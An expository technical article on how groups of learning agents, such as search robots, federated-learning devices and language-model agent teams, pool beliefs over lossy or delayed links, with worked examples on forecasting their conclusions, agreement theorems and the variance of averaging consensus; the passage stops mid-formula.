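# Predicting what groups of learning agents conclude when their communication fails

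## How agents pool what they observe, and how communication fails

In a group of learning agents, each program or machine observes part of the world, revises its beliefs, and exchanges messages with the others so that the group can know more than any one member. The links between them often lose, delay or alter some messages, so the group may reach a different conclusion than it would have without these failures.

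In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four robots searching for a single target on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. One robot starts in each corner, and the target sits in one of the 2,500 cells, chosen at random. Each robot sees a patch of 25 cells centred on its own, moves one cell per step, and has 200 steps. Walking in a straight line, it sees about five new cells per step, so alone it can cover at most 1,000 cells, or 40 percent of the grid, and it depends on the other robots' broadcasts for the rest. At each step a robot may broadcast where it thinks the target is. The channel drops some of these broadcasts and, depending on the setting, delivers the others up to three steps late. Losses grow when several robots transmit at once. If the base loss rate is p and n robots send together, each message is lost with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and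 all four robots sending, that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

### Agents, beliefs and conclusions

An agent is a program or machine that observes, updates what it believes, and may act on it. Farr and colleagues prefer "agent" to "robot" because their methods also apply to software on a computer network. An observation is what an agent gets from its own sensors or tools, such as a patch of 25 cells with no target in it. Other agents learn of it only through messages. An agent's belief about a question is its current probability, estimate or stated answer. In the search, a robot's belief is a list of 2,500 probabilities, one per cell, that add up to 1.

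Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2016), in *A Tutorial on Distributed (Non-Bayesian) Learning*, give a general mathematical version. There is a set of hypotheses, and for each hypothesis θ an agent has a model ℓ(s | θ) of how probable an observation s would be if θ were true. On seeing s, the agent multiplies its old probability for each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to s, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

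μ_new(θ) ∝ μ_old(θ) × ℓ(s | θ)

An agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief on its own observations. To use what others send, it needs a pooling rule, a procedure for combining their beliefs or data with its own. Many pooling rules are weighted averages, either of the probabilities or of their logarithms. The simulated robots give more weight to senders that are more certain, as measured by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ b(c) log b(c), where b(c) is the probability of cell c. Entropy is zero when a belief puts all its probability on one cell, and highest (log 2,500, about 7.8) when all cells are equally probable. A sender's weight is proportional to 1/H, with a ceiling of 0.8, so three senders with entropies of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The rule treats confidence as a sign of being well informed, which it often is, but a robot can also be confident and wrong.

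A group's conclusion is the belief, answer or policy it settles on, or the set of them if it splits. A group can split even when its radios work. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a Washington think tank's report on military autonomy, opens with a fictional case in which two drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other, with equal confidence, as a friendly personnel carrier, while jamming keeps any human from deciding between them. A group can also agree and still be wrong, so Farr and colleagues measure separately how far the robots' beliefs differ from one another and how much probability the robots assign to the cell where the target actually is.

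### Adding evidence on the log-odds scale

Pooling is easier to follow on a logarithmic scale, where evidence can be added. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the final odds equal the initial odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the final log odds equal the initial log odds plus the log-likelihood ratio.

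Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing used these logarithms in codebreaking and named their units: a "ban" for base 10, a "natural ban" for base e, and a "deciban" for a tenth of a ban. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant in 1941, thought the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can register was about a deciban or half a deciban. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds.

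Suppose the team is trying to determine whether the target is in the northern half of the grid, and starts at even odds, or 0 bits. One robot picks up a signal that is twice as probable if the target is in the north than if it is in the south (+1 bit). Another's signal is four times as probable (+2 bits), and a third's is half as probable (−1 bit). The total is 0 + 1 + 2 − 1 = +2 bits, which means odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. These figures come from a worked example in Arbital's online guide *Bayes' rule*. If the +2 message is lost, the total is 0 and the team stays at even odds.

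The sum is valid only if the observations are independent once the truth is fixed. For example, if we know the target is in the north, one robot's reading must give us no further information about another's. Two reports of the same reading don't meet this condition.

When a robot searches a place and finds nothing, that is evidence that the target is not there. *HEROIC* (Chauhan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one flying and one walking robot, each of which stores, for every cell of its map, the log-odds that the cell contains a target. When a robot inspects a cell and detects nothing, it adds log(1 − p) to the cell's log-odds, where p is the probability that it would have detected a target there. The paper's formula sets p at 0.6 for distances up to 15 metres and at 0.3 for 30 metres. In natural logarithms, detecting nothing therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.92 within 15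 metres and by 0.36 at 30 metres.

### What agents send one another

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) was an early paper to compare what learning agents might share. Its agents were hunters on a grid that learned by trial and error to catch prey, and they could exchange what they currently sensed, whole episodes of experience, or the policies they had learned. Later systems have also shared probabilistic beliefs, written messages and stored memories. What agents share determines what a receiver can still find out or correct after a message arrives.

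An agent that receives raw observations has to interpret them itself. In one of Tan's experiments, a scout that cannot catch prey sends its movements and sightings to a hunter at every step, and the hunter works out where the prey is relative to itself. A receiver of raw data can apply its own model of the sensor and discard readings it distrusts. If readings carry labels, it can also recognise duplicates. Whole episodes preserve the order of events, and a second hunter can replay them to improve its own policy. Sharing raw data uses bandwidth and spreads bad data along with good. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) analyses agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. If each agent broadcasts every reading and each receiver adds it to its own records, a single falsified reading in a team of ten enters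 all ten agents' estimates.

Beliefs and summaries take less bandwidth to send than raw observations. Shi also considers agents that send the number of times they have tried each option and the total reward it has given. The receiver can compute the exact average but cannot recover the individual readings. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) deals with robots that lose contact and merge their probability maps when they reconnect, because sending their full histories would take too much bandwidth. Each map keeps the sender's estimate and uncertainty for every cell but not the observations behind them, so a receiver cannot tell whether two robots with matching beliefs made separate observations or are relying on the same one.

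Counting visits can restore part of the information that the map leaves out. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (2026) weights each robot's belief about a cell according to how often the robot has visited that cell since the last merge. The counts return to zero after each merge so that old visits are not counted again. Other designs send less than a full map. In Farr and colleagues' design, robots send their five most probable cells with the probabilities and the entropy, or, in a smaller version, only the most probable cell and the entropy. The least detailed message in Shi's comparison names a recommended option and gives no reward figures.

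Agents that share policies or model updates pass on what they have learned to do, but not the experience they learned it from. *Hurts to Be Too Early*, by Naghizadeh, Gorlatova and colleagues, defines a policy as a mapping from what an agent observes to the probability of each action. Tan's hunters averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps. He found that this worked only for agents of the same kind, whereas agents with different eyesight could still learn from one another's episodes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also studies hunters and prey, in four set-ups: no sharing, shared observations, shared policy parameters, and both kinds of sharing.

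In federated learning, many devices train one model by sharing updates to it instead of their data. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the standard method, in which a server selects some of the devices in each round and averages their proposed updates. If three devices propose updates of +0.4, 0 and −0.1 to a parameter, the average is +0.1. Without the third device, the average is +0.2, and it is impossible to tell from that number that a device was missing.

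Language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions, usually exchange text. Text can convey reasons, conditions and doubts that a probability map cannot. The robots of Chauhan and colleagues coordinate only in natural language, so a human operator can read the exchange and redirect the team with one message. But text leaves out exact probabilities unless the sender writes them down, and two models may interpret the same sentence differently.

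Some teams also keep a shared pool of past experience. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions a system that saves agents' steps there as prompt-answer pairs after a language model screens them. Such a pool can easily keep an answer without the circumstances in which it was right. *MemCo* (2026) makes the related point that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment and the decision it faces.

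### How messages fail

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues communication faults in language-model teams, drawing on 31 standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies. It distinguishes where a fault begins from what the receiving agent sees. For example, if interference damages a packet and the network sends it again, the agent may notice only that a message is late. Agents form their beliefs from what they see, so the list below describes disruptions as they appear to the receiving agent. The list also includes deliberate falsehood, and its examples come from the robot search.

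- Loss: a robot reports that it has searched the north-east corner, and the report never arrives.
- Delay: a robot sends a sighting at step 40, and the others receive it at step 43, after turning the wrong way.
- Reordering: "target at the bridge" leaves before "false alarm" but arrives after it, so the receiver ends up believing the sighting.
- Duplication: a sender that gets no acknowledgement repeats its message, and the receiver files one sighting twice.
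- One-way links: a drone's strong transmitter reaches a ground robot, whose weaker signal does not reach the drone.
- A split network: a ridge cuts the team into two pairs, and each pair hears only itself.
- Altered content: row 14 arrives as row 41, or a written report loses its last sentence.
- False messages: a robot under an intruder's control broadcasts a sighting that never happened, and the broadcast arrives intact.

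The simplest measure of a link's reliability is its delivery rate, the probability that a message sent over it arrives. A link that loses 30 percent of its messages has a delivery rate of 0.7. The rate may depend on what the agents do. In the simulated search, for example, every extra transmission makes the others less likely to arrive.

Often the receiver cannot tell what has gone wrong, or that anything has. In one version of the search, a robot transmits only when its entropy has changed by at least 0.20 since its last message, so its silence may mean that it has learned little or that its message was lost. Serial numbers reveal duplicates and messages out of order, but they reveal a missing message only once a later one arrives. Checksums catch most accidental damage to the bits. Neither is much help when the content was already incomplete or wrong before it was sent, and text is especially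 vulnerable to this problem. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a message in ordinary language can lose required evidence and the next agent can still process it.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, add two cases in which the network delivers a message but the group is still harmed. An update can arrive after the receiver has already reasoned from outdated information. A message can also contain a malicious instruction even though the network has confirmed who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way.

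### Where the question arises

In the simplest setting, a sensor network, many small devices each take noisy readings and share a limited radio channel. Robots in a team also move, so the links between them change as they act. Naghizadeh and colleagues mention drones that watch for poachers and robots in disaster relief, and Hu and colleagues describe a car that needs a roadside unit's view of a pedestrian its own sensors cannot see. In federated learning, the usual problem is that devices drop out when batteries run low or connections fail, so the set of contributors changes from round to round. Teams of language-model agents have the same problems even in office work and programming, because the agents often run on separate machines and reach one another, their tools and the models over a network.

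## What it means to predict a group's conclusion

Whether a group's conclusion is predictable depends on who is predicting, when, and with what information. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, study agents who each receive a private signal and then repeatedly tell their neighbours which of two answers they consider more likely. Every message arrives, so the private signals determine everything that follows. Anyone who knew those signals could in principle compute the group's conclusion, though the computation can be too hard to carry out. If the links were unreliable, they would also need to know which messages would fail to arrive.

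The designer has much less information. Before the system runs, the designer knows the algorithm, including the agents' update and pooling rules, and may have estimates of sensor accuracy and delivery rates. They don't know what the agents will observe or which messages will get lost. An operator halfway through the mission knows more, and an investigator with complete logs can replay the mission.

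Policy documents often use the word "predictable" without saying who is predicting. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes "significant ambiguity" about the word's meaning. It announces Holland Michel's study of military AI, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which explains predictability as the idea that "AI should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons. But "expect" can mean either require or forecast. A commander may require a robot team to find its target and also forecast that it will fail in fog. If it does fail in fog, the forecast was right, but the team did not do what the commander required. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, use the forecasting sense. They define predictability as the degree to which one can answer what an AI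 system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. A system can be predictable in this sense without its reasons being intelligible, since a designer may know how often a team errs without being able to explain any particular error.

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, define unpredictability in the forecasting sense as the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a given family can achieve with a limited budget of data or computation. One possible penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best forecast is always 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. More computation cannot lower this penalty, though it could help with uncertainty that comes from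 a poor model or missing information. Messages lost to random interference are like the coin flips, but a better map might let a designer forecast losses behind a ridge.

### Four grades of forecast

Suppose a flying scout and a ground robot must decide whether a target is in the northern or southern half of an area, and both halves are equally likely. The scout's reading is right 90 percent of the time and the ground robot's 60 percent, with independent errors. The scout always sends its reading, over a link that delivers 70 percent of messages. The ground robot decides for both. It adopts the scout's reading if the message arrives and otherwise uses its own. This rule is sensible because the scout's reading provides 3.2 bits of evidence and the ground robot's only 0.6.

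The most demanding forecast is of the exact conclusion, for example that the team will decide "north". The designer cannot make this forecast here because the conclusion depends on readings the robots have not yet taken.

A probability distribution over the possible conclusions is easier to give. If the target is in the north, the team decides "north" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, and "south" with probability 0.19. But this relies on an assumed delivery rate, which may be wrong.

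A bound needs fewer assumptions. If the designer knows only that losses are independent of the readings, the team is right with probability 0.6 + 0.3d, where d is the delivery rate, so the probability must be between 60 and 90 percent. A jammer who knew both readings could do more damage by blocking the scout's message only when the scout is right and the ground robot is wrong. The team would then be right only when both readings are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the time. No pattern of losses can push it lower. An operator can also use bounds to decide when to use the system. If losses are independent of the readings and d is at least two-thirds, the team is right at least 80 percent of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which one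 can predict that a system will work.

Finally, the designer may be able to guarantee that the conclusion does not depend on message delivery. In the example, this is already true whenever the two readings match, which happens in 58 percent of runs. To make it true of every run, the designer could have the scout repeat its message until it gets through, and have the ground robot wait for it. The team would then be right 90 percent of the time, provided the message eventually arrives. Having the ground robot ignore the scout would give the same guarantee but only 60 percent accuracy, so the guarantee is worth little unless the designer also knows how accurate the resulting conclusion is.

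### Forecasting a verdict nobody knows yet

One might object that a designer who could predict the group's conclusion would not need learners. A designer who knew the team would decide "north", and trusted that decision, could skip the search. A learning group is useful because its conclusion depends on things its designer doesn't know, so it seems a useful group has to be unpredictable.

Before the mission, the designer can't predict exactly what the team will conclude, and gives each verdict a probability of 50 percent. But they can forecast how the verdict depends on the truth. If the target is in the north, the team will decide "north" with probability 81 percent, and if it is in the south, the team will decide "south" with the same probability. A conditional forecast like this gives the probability of each conclusion for each possible state of the world, and the designer can work it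 out without knowing where the target is. Zhou, Casares and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, whose passengers don't need to predict every action the car takes, only whether it will get them there safely.

A conditional forecast also remains valid when the prior probabilities change, as long as the agents keep the same rule. Suppose that on another mission there is only a 10 percent chance that the target is in the north. The team is still right 81 percent of the time in either case, but someone who hears the verdict "north" should now believe it with a probability of only

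0.1 × 0.81 / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.19) ≈ 32 percent.

The designer needs a list of possible states of the world and a model of what the agents would observe in each. This is easy enough for a search grid, which has one state per cell. But nobody can make such a list for a team of language models writing a business plan, so the designer may have to forecast something cruder, such as whether the plan will pass a review.

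### Uncertainty from observations and from the network

Even when we fix the truth, the team's verdict varies from run to run, partly because the readings vary and partly because the network loses different messages. The law of total variance separates these. Let Y be 1 if the team decides "north" and 0 if it decides "south", and let O stand for the two readings. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | O]) + E[Var(Y | O)].

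Here E[Y | O] is the average verdict over many runs with the same readings, so Var(E[Y | O]) measures how much the verdict varies because of the readings. Var(Y | O) is the variance that remains when the readings stay the same, and only the network can cause it.

If the target is in the north, the verdict's total variance is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154. The readings conflict in 42 percent of runs. In those runs the verdict depends on whether the message arrives, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The network therefore contributes 0.42 × 0.21 = 0.088, or 57 percent of the total, and the observations contribute the other 43 percent.

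We could also do the calculation in the opposite order, starting with how much the average verdict depends on delivery. The average is 0.9 when the message arrives and 0.6 when it does not, so the variance due to delivery alone is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.019, only 12 percent of the total. The two orders give different answers because a lost message matters only when the readings conflict, so 45 percent of the variance comes from the interaction between the observations and the network. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) distinguishes an input's main effect, which it has alone, from its total effect, which includes its interactions with other inputs. These are 12 and 57 percent for the network, and 43 and 88 percent for the observations. A designer who reports a single figure should say which one it is. Perfect delivery would reduce the variance by 42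 percent, to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so neither figure for the network can be used to predict the effect of a better radio.

This way of splitting the variance assumes that the inputs are independent. The inputs in the four-robot search are dependent, because what the robots see affects how many of them transmit, and therefore how many messages get lost. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) mentions Shapley effects as an alternative, which can divide the variance even when inputs depend on one another.

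If we let the truth vary, the total variance of the verdict rises to 0.25, and the target's position accounts for 38 percent of it. The designer wants this share to be large, because the verdict should change when the truth does.

### Agreement, accuracy and repeatability

A team that decides "north" whatever it sees is perfectly predictable. Its members always agree and every rerun gives the same result, but it is right only half the time. Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a classifier that sends every complaint to the wrong department, so one can be certain in advance that it will be wrong.

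A conclusion is repeatable if the same observations lead to it again. When the scout and the ground robot have conflicting readings, two runs with those same readings reach the same verdict only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A program with no randomness and no lost messages always reaches the same conclusion from the same inputs, but a designer who doesn't know those inputs may still be unable to predict it.

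In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people, Alice and Bob, start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof starts from the smallest event that is common knowledge. This event consists of separate cases that Alice can tell apart, and she gives the same probability, q₁, in each of them, so her average over the whole event is also q₁. By the same argument, Bob's average is q₂. Since they share a prior, these are the same average, so q₁ = q₂.

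Aumann's theorem does not explain how people come to have common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two agents can reach it by taking turns announcing and revising their probabilities, if each can distinguish only finitely many cases. They constructed examples in which the agents disagree and each repeats its own probability for any chosen number of steps before they suddenly agree, so a designer can't assume that an exchange is over because the beliefs have stopped changing. Approximate agreement need not take long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two agents can very probably get within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, no matter how much they know.

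However, they may agree on a poor answer. Suppose that Alice and Bob each hold one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether their bits differ. Alice cannot tell from her own bit, so she announces 50 percent, and so does Bob. They agree at once and have no reason to change their minds, although their two bits together would settle the question. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use this example to distinguish agreement from accuracy, which they define as closeness to what the agents would believe if they pooled everything they knew. This standard is useful for judging communication because it doesn't count bad observations against the network. By this standard, the scout and the ground robot lose nine percentage points to the network, since they are right 81 percent of the time and would be right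 90 percent of the time with perfect delivery.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such failures are rare, in the sense that with probability 1 the exchange leads to the pooled answer in a single step. For example, if each bit is 1 with probability 51 percent, Alice announces 49 percent when she holds a 1 and 51 percent when she holds a 0, so Bob can infer her bit. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a commentary on the paper, gives a similar example with slightly loaded dice. But this depends on announcing exact probabilities. If Alice and Bob round theirs to the nearest 10 percent to save bandwidth, both announce 50 percent again and learn nothing.

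Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, found that agreement does pool the agents' information if their private signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. This is also the condition for adding log-likelihood ratios. The two random bits don't meet it, because once we know that they differ, either bit tells us the other. When the condition holds, the agents' unshared information is worth at most the sum of what each agent's part is worth separately. If n agents each have at most ε left to contribute, the group is therefore missing at most nε. Frongillo and colleagues use a related condition, that a signal is worth less to someone who already has the other signal. The two bits violate this condition too, because Bob's bit is worthless alone but decisive to anyone who knows Alice's.

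These results all concern ideal Bayesian agents, but real learners are not ideal Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) recovers the agreement theorems, with the same quantitative bounds, from weaker assumptions about calibration. An agent is calibrated, roughly, if events it gives a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to study when agreement also pools the agents' information. Well-calibrated agents can still agree on something false if, for instance, someone has altered their messages.

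Unreliable links cause a further difficulty, because common knowledge requires more than each agent knowing the other's probability. Aumann gives an example with four equally probable states, which we can treat as four strips of land, numbered 1 to 4, that two robots search for a target. Each robot estimates the probability that the target is in an outer strip (1 or 4), and it is actually in strip 1. The ground robot can tell only that the target is in strip 1 or 2, so its probability is 1/2. The scout can tell only that the target is not in strip 4, so its probability is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, and they still disagree. If the scout announces 1/3 over a perfect link, the ground robot learns nothing new and replies with 1/2. But if the target were in strip 3, the announcement would have ruled out strip 4, and the ground robot would have replied with 0. The scout can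 therefore exclude strip 3, and its probability changes to 1/2.

If the scout's link delivers only 70 percent of messages, with no acknowledgements, a reply of 1/2 might also mean that the target is in strip 3 and the scout's announcement got lost. The scout has to allow for this, so its probability for an outer strip becomes 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.3), or about 43 percent. The ground robot stays at 50 percent. They disagree even if both messages arrived, because the scout cannot be sure that its own did.

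## Averaging over unreliable links: agreement on a random number

The scout in the last example disagreed with the ground robot because it allowed for messages that the link might have lost. Many agents do nothing so elaborate. Each holds a single number, say an estimate of the temperature in a building, and in every round it replaces that number with the plain average of its own and whatever numbers arrive. If nothing arrives, it keeps the number it has. This is repeated averaging, or the DeGroot model, which Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022), in *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, call arguably the most prominent model of non-Bayesian social learning. In symbols,

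x(k) = W(k) x(k − 1).

Here x(k) is the list of all n agents' numbers after round k, and W(k) is an n-by-n table of weights. Row i holds the weights that agent i gives to each agent's number in round k, and they add up to 1. If agent 1 hears from agents 2 and 5, its row has 1/3 in columns 1, 2 and 5 and zeros elsewhere. If the message from agent 5 gets lost, the row has 1/2 in columns 1 and 2 instead, so random losses make W(k) random.

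### Why the agents agree, and on what

An average lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it, so the largest number in the group never rises and the smallest never falls. If the starting values lie between 18 and 22 degrees, so does any conclusion the group reaches, whichever messages are lost. This bound holds even if a jammer chooses which messages to block, provided nobody alters the numbers on the way. It also tightens as the system runs. An operator who sees that every number is between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees already knows the conclusion to within 0.2 degrees.

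The range bound alone does not guarantee agreement, since agents that never hear one another could keep their different numbers. Preciado, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2009), in *Variance Analysis of Randomized Consensus in Switching Directed Networks*, use a condition that two of them had proved earlier. If each round's W(k) is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agents agree with probability 1 exactly when the second-largest eigenvalue of the average matrix E[W(k)] is less than 1 in absolute value. Roughly, this eigenvalue is the factor by which disagreement shrinks per round under average conditions. The condition holds even if links lose many messages, as long as some get through. It fails if a ridge permanently cuts a team into two pairs, because the eigenvalue is then 1 and each pair can settle on its own number.

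The consensus value, written x*, is the number the agents end up agreeing on. It would be the average of the starting values if messages always arrived in both directions at once, because A and B would both move to their midpoint and the sum of their numbers would stay the same. When only A hears B, A moves and B doesn't, so the sum changes. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) gives this failure to preserve the sum as the reason ordinary averaging on one-way networks can settle on a biased value. With random losses, the sum changes by a different amount in each run, so the consensus value is random too.

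### Two agents in full

Let A start at 0 and B at 1, and let each message arrive half the time, independently of the other. A round then has four equally likely outcomes.

| Messages that arrive | A's new number | B's new number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| B's only | 0.5 | 1 |
| A's only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the four possible outcomes of the first round, one leaves the gap between the agents at 1, two halve it, and one closes it. On average the gap halves in each round, so after ten rounds the average gap is less than a thousandth.

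The set-up treats A and B alike, so the mean of the consensus value is 0.5. To find its variance, call it v, we can ignore the rounds in which nothing arrives, because they change nothing. That leaves three outcomes with probability 1/3 each. If both messages arrive, the consensus value is 0.5 and no uncertainty remains. If only B's arrives, the agents are at 0.5 and 1, which is the original problem at half the size. Halving the gap divides the variance by four, so the consensus value now has mean 0.75 and variance v/4. If only A's arrives, it has mean 0.25 and variance v/4. The total variance is the average of the variances that remain plus the variance of the three means:

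v = (2/3)(v/4) + (2/3)(0.25)² = v/6 + 1/24.

This gives v = 1/20 = 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. So two agents who start at 0 and 1 will certainly agree, but typically on a number about 0.2 away from the true average.

In this small case we can write down the whole distribution of the consensus value. It is 1/2 with probability 1/3, 1/4 or 3/4 with probability 1/9 each, and 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 with probability 1/27 each. Each time the denominator doubles, there are twice as many possible values, each a third as probable.

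A designer usually doesn't know the starting values either. Suppose each of the two is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the time they match, and the range bound then fixes the conclusion whatever the network does. Otherwise the network adds a variance of 0.05, so it contributes 0.025 on average. The starting values contribute 0.125, the variance of their average. The conclusion therefore has a total variance of 0.15, and one sixth of it comes from the network.

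When the agents start at 0 and 1, the same calculation for any delivery rate p gives the consensus value a variance of (1 − p) / (4(3 − p)). This is 0.012 at p = 0.9 and 0.078 at p = 0.1. As p approaches zero, the time to reach agreement grows without limit, but the variance rises only to 1/12, or 0.083. Messages then arrive so rarely that they almost never arrive together, and each arrival narrows the possible range to its upper or lower half with equal probability, which makes the consensus value uniform between 0 and 1.

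### From two agents to n

In any run, the consensus value is a weighted average of the starting values:

x* = s₁x₁(0) + s₂x₂(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0).

The shares s₁ to sₙ are non-negative and add up to 1. They depend on which messages arrive and not on the starting values. Preciado and colleagues worked out the variance for n agents when every agent can hear every other, and each message arrives with the same probability p, independently of all the rest. Writing x̄ for the average of the starting values, they found

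Var(x*) = ((1 − ρ) / δ) × Σ (xᵢ(0) − x̄)²,

where

ρ = p(n − 1) / (p(n − 2) + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) and δ = n + n(n − 1)ρ.

The parameters δ and ρ describe how uneven the shares are. The average of one agent's squared share is 1/δ, and ρ is the average product of two different agents' shares divided by 1/δ. With perfect delivery, every share is 1/n, so ρ = 1 and the variance is zero. The mean of x* is x̄ at any delivery rate above zero. For two agents and p = 0.5, the formula gives ρ = 2/3 and δ = 10/3, and again a variance of 0.05.

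The variance of the conclusion equals the variance of the starting values (their average squared distance from x̄) multiplied by n(1 − ρ)/δ. For ten agents, this multiplier is 1.1 percent when p = 0.5 (ρ = 0.900, δ = 91.0) and 5.8 percent when p = 0.1 (ρ = 0.620, δ = 65.8). The standard deviation of the conclusion is therefore about 10 percent of the starting values' standard deviation when p = 0.5, and about 24 percent when p = 0.1.

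The network can matter more than these percentages suggest, because averaging ten observations also removes most of their noise. If the ten starting values are independent readings with the same variance, their average has a tenth of that variance. The network then contributes 9 percent of the conclusion's total variance at p = 0.5 and 34 percent at p = 0.1.

A designer who doesn't know the delivery rate can still bound the variance the network adds. As p falls towards zero, ρ falls to 1/2 and the multiplier rises to 1/(n + 1). For ten agents, the network therefore adds at most 9.1 percent of the variance of the starting values, as long as all links are equally reliable and lose messages independently.

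Adding agents does not always make the conclusion more predictable. Preciado and colleagues held the expected number of links per agent at about five by setting p = 5/n, and varied the group size from 5 to 50. With five agents, every message arrives and the variance is zero. The variance then climbs steeply, peaks at nine agents, and falls slowly, eventually in proportion to 1/n. It rises at first because adding agents makes every link less reliable, and falls later because the reduction in each agent's share outweighs this. The peak is low and flat, with a multiplier of 1.1 percent at both nine and ten agents, compared with 0.4 percent at fifty. They checked the formula against the variance of the consensus value across 100 simulated runs at each size.

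*Distributed Averaging in Opinion Dynamics* (Berenbrink, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2022) studies networks of any shape in which one randomly chosen agent at a time averages its number with those of some randomly chosen neighbours. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, the variance of the consensus value is of the order of Σ (xᵢ(0) − x̄)² / n², whether the network is a ring or connects everyone. In such networks, a designer can therefore estimate roughly how random the conclusion will be without knowing which agents are connected.

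"Of the order of" leaves out a constant factor, which can depend on which agents start with which values. In the model of Elboim and colleagues, an agent replaces its number with its neighbours' average at random moments. When all agents have equally many neighbours, the paper's upper and lower bounds on the variance are equal, so the variance is exactly half the average squared difference between neighbours, divided by n. Four agents in a ring with values 0, 0, 1, 1 give a variance of 0.0625. Rearranging the values as 0, 1, 0, 1 doubles it to 0.125, because every agent then differs from both its neighbours.

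Agreement may also take too long to be useful. Elboim and colleagues proved that the expected time to near-agreement grows at most polynomially with the number of agents on two-way networks, but exponentially on some one-way networks. A robot team limited to 200 steps might stop long before its estimates get close to the consensus value.

### Unequal links and influence weights

So far, the mean consensus value has equaled the true average despite lost messages. This changes when some agents receive messages more reliably than others. An agent's influence weight is its long-run share in the group's conclusion, here the average of its share sᵢ over many runs. The mean consensus value is the sum of the starting values, each multiplied by its agent's influence weight.

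For two agents, let p_A be the probability that a message reaches A, and p_B the probability that one reaches B. In each round A moves halfway towards B with probability p_A, and B moves halfway towards A with probability p_B. Now take a weighted sum of their numbers, with weights a and b that add up to 1. On average these moves cancel in the sum if a × p_A = b × p_B, and then its expected value never changes. At the end both numbers equal x*, so the sum does too, and its starting value must be the mean of x*. Solving for the weights gives

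a = p_B / (p_A + p_B) and b = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The agent that hears less has more influence. If a drone's strong transmitter reaches a ground robot 90 percent of the time, and the robot's weak signal reaches the drone 30 percent of the time, the drone's influence weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent and the robot's is 25 percent. If the drone starts at 0 and the robot at 1, the mean conclusion is 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the drone's receiver breaks completely, the drone keeps its number permanently and the robot gradually adopts it. The quality of their sensors doesn't affect these results.

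Preciado, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2010), in *On Asymptotic Consensus Value in Directed Random Networks*, extend this to larger networks in which each agent i can hear cᵢ neighbours, each with probability pᵢ. The influence weight of agent i is proportional to cᵢ / (1 − mᵢ), where

mᵢ = (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^(cᵢ+1)) / (pᵢ(cᵢ + 1))

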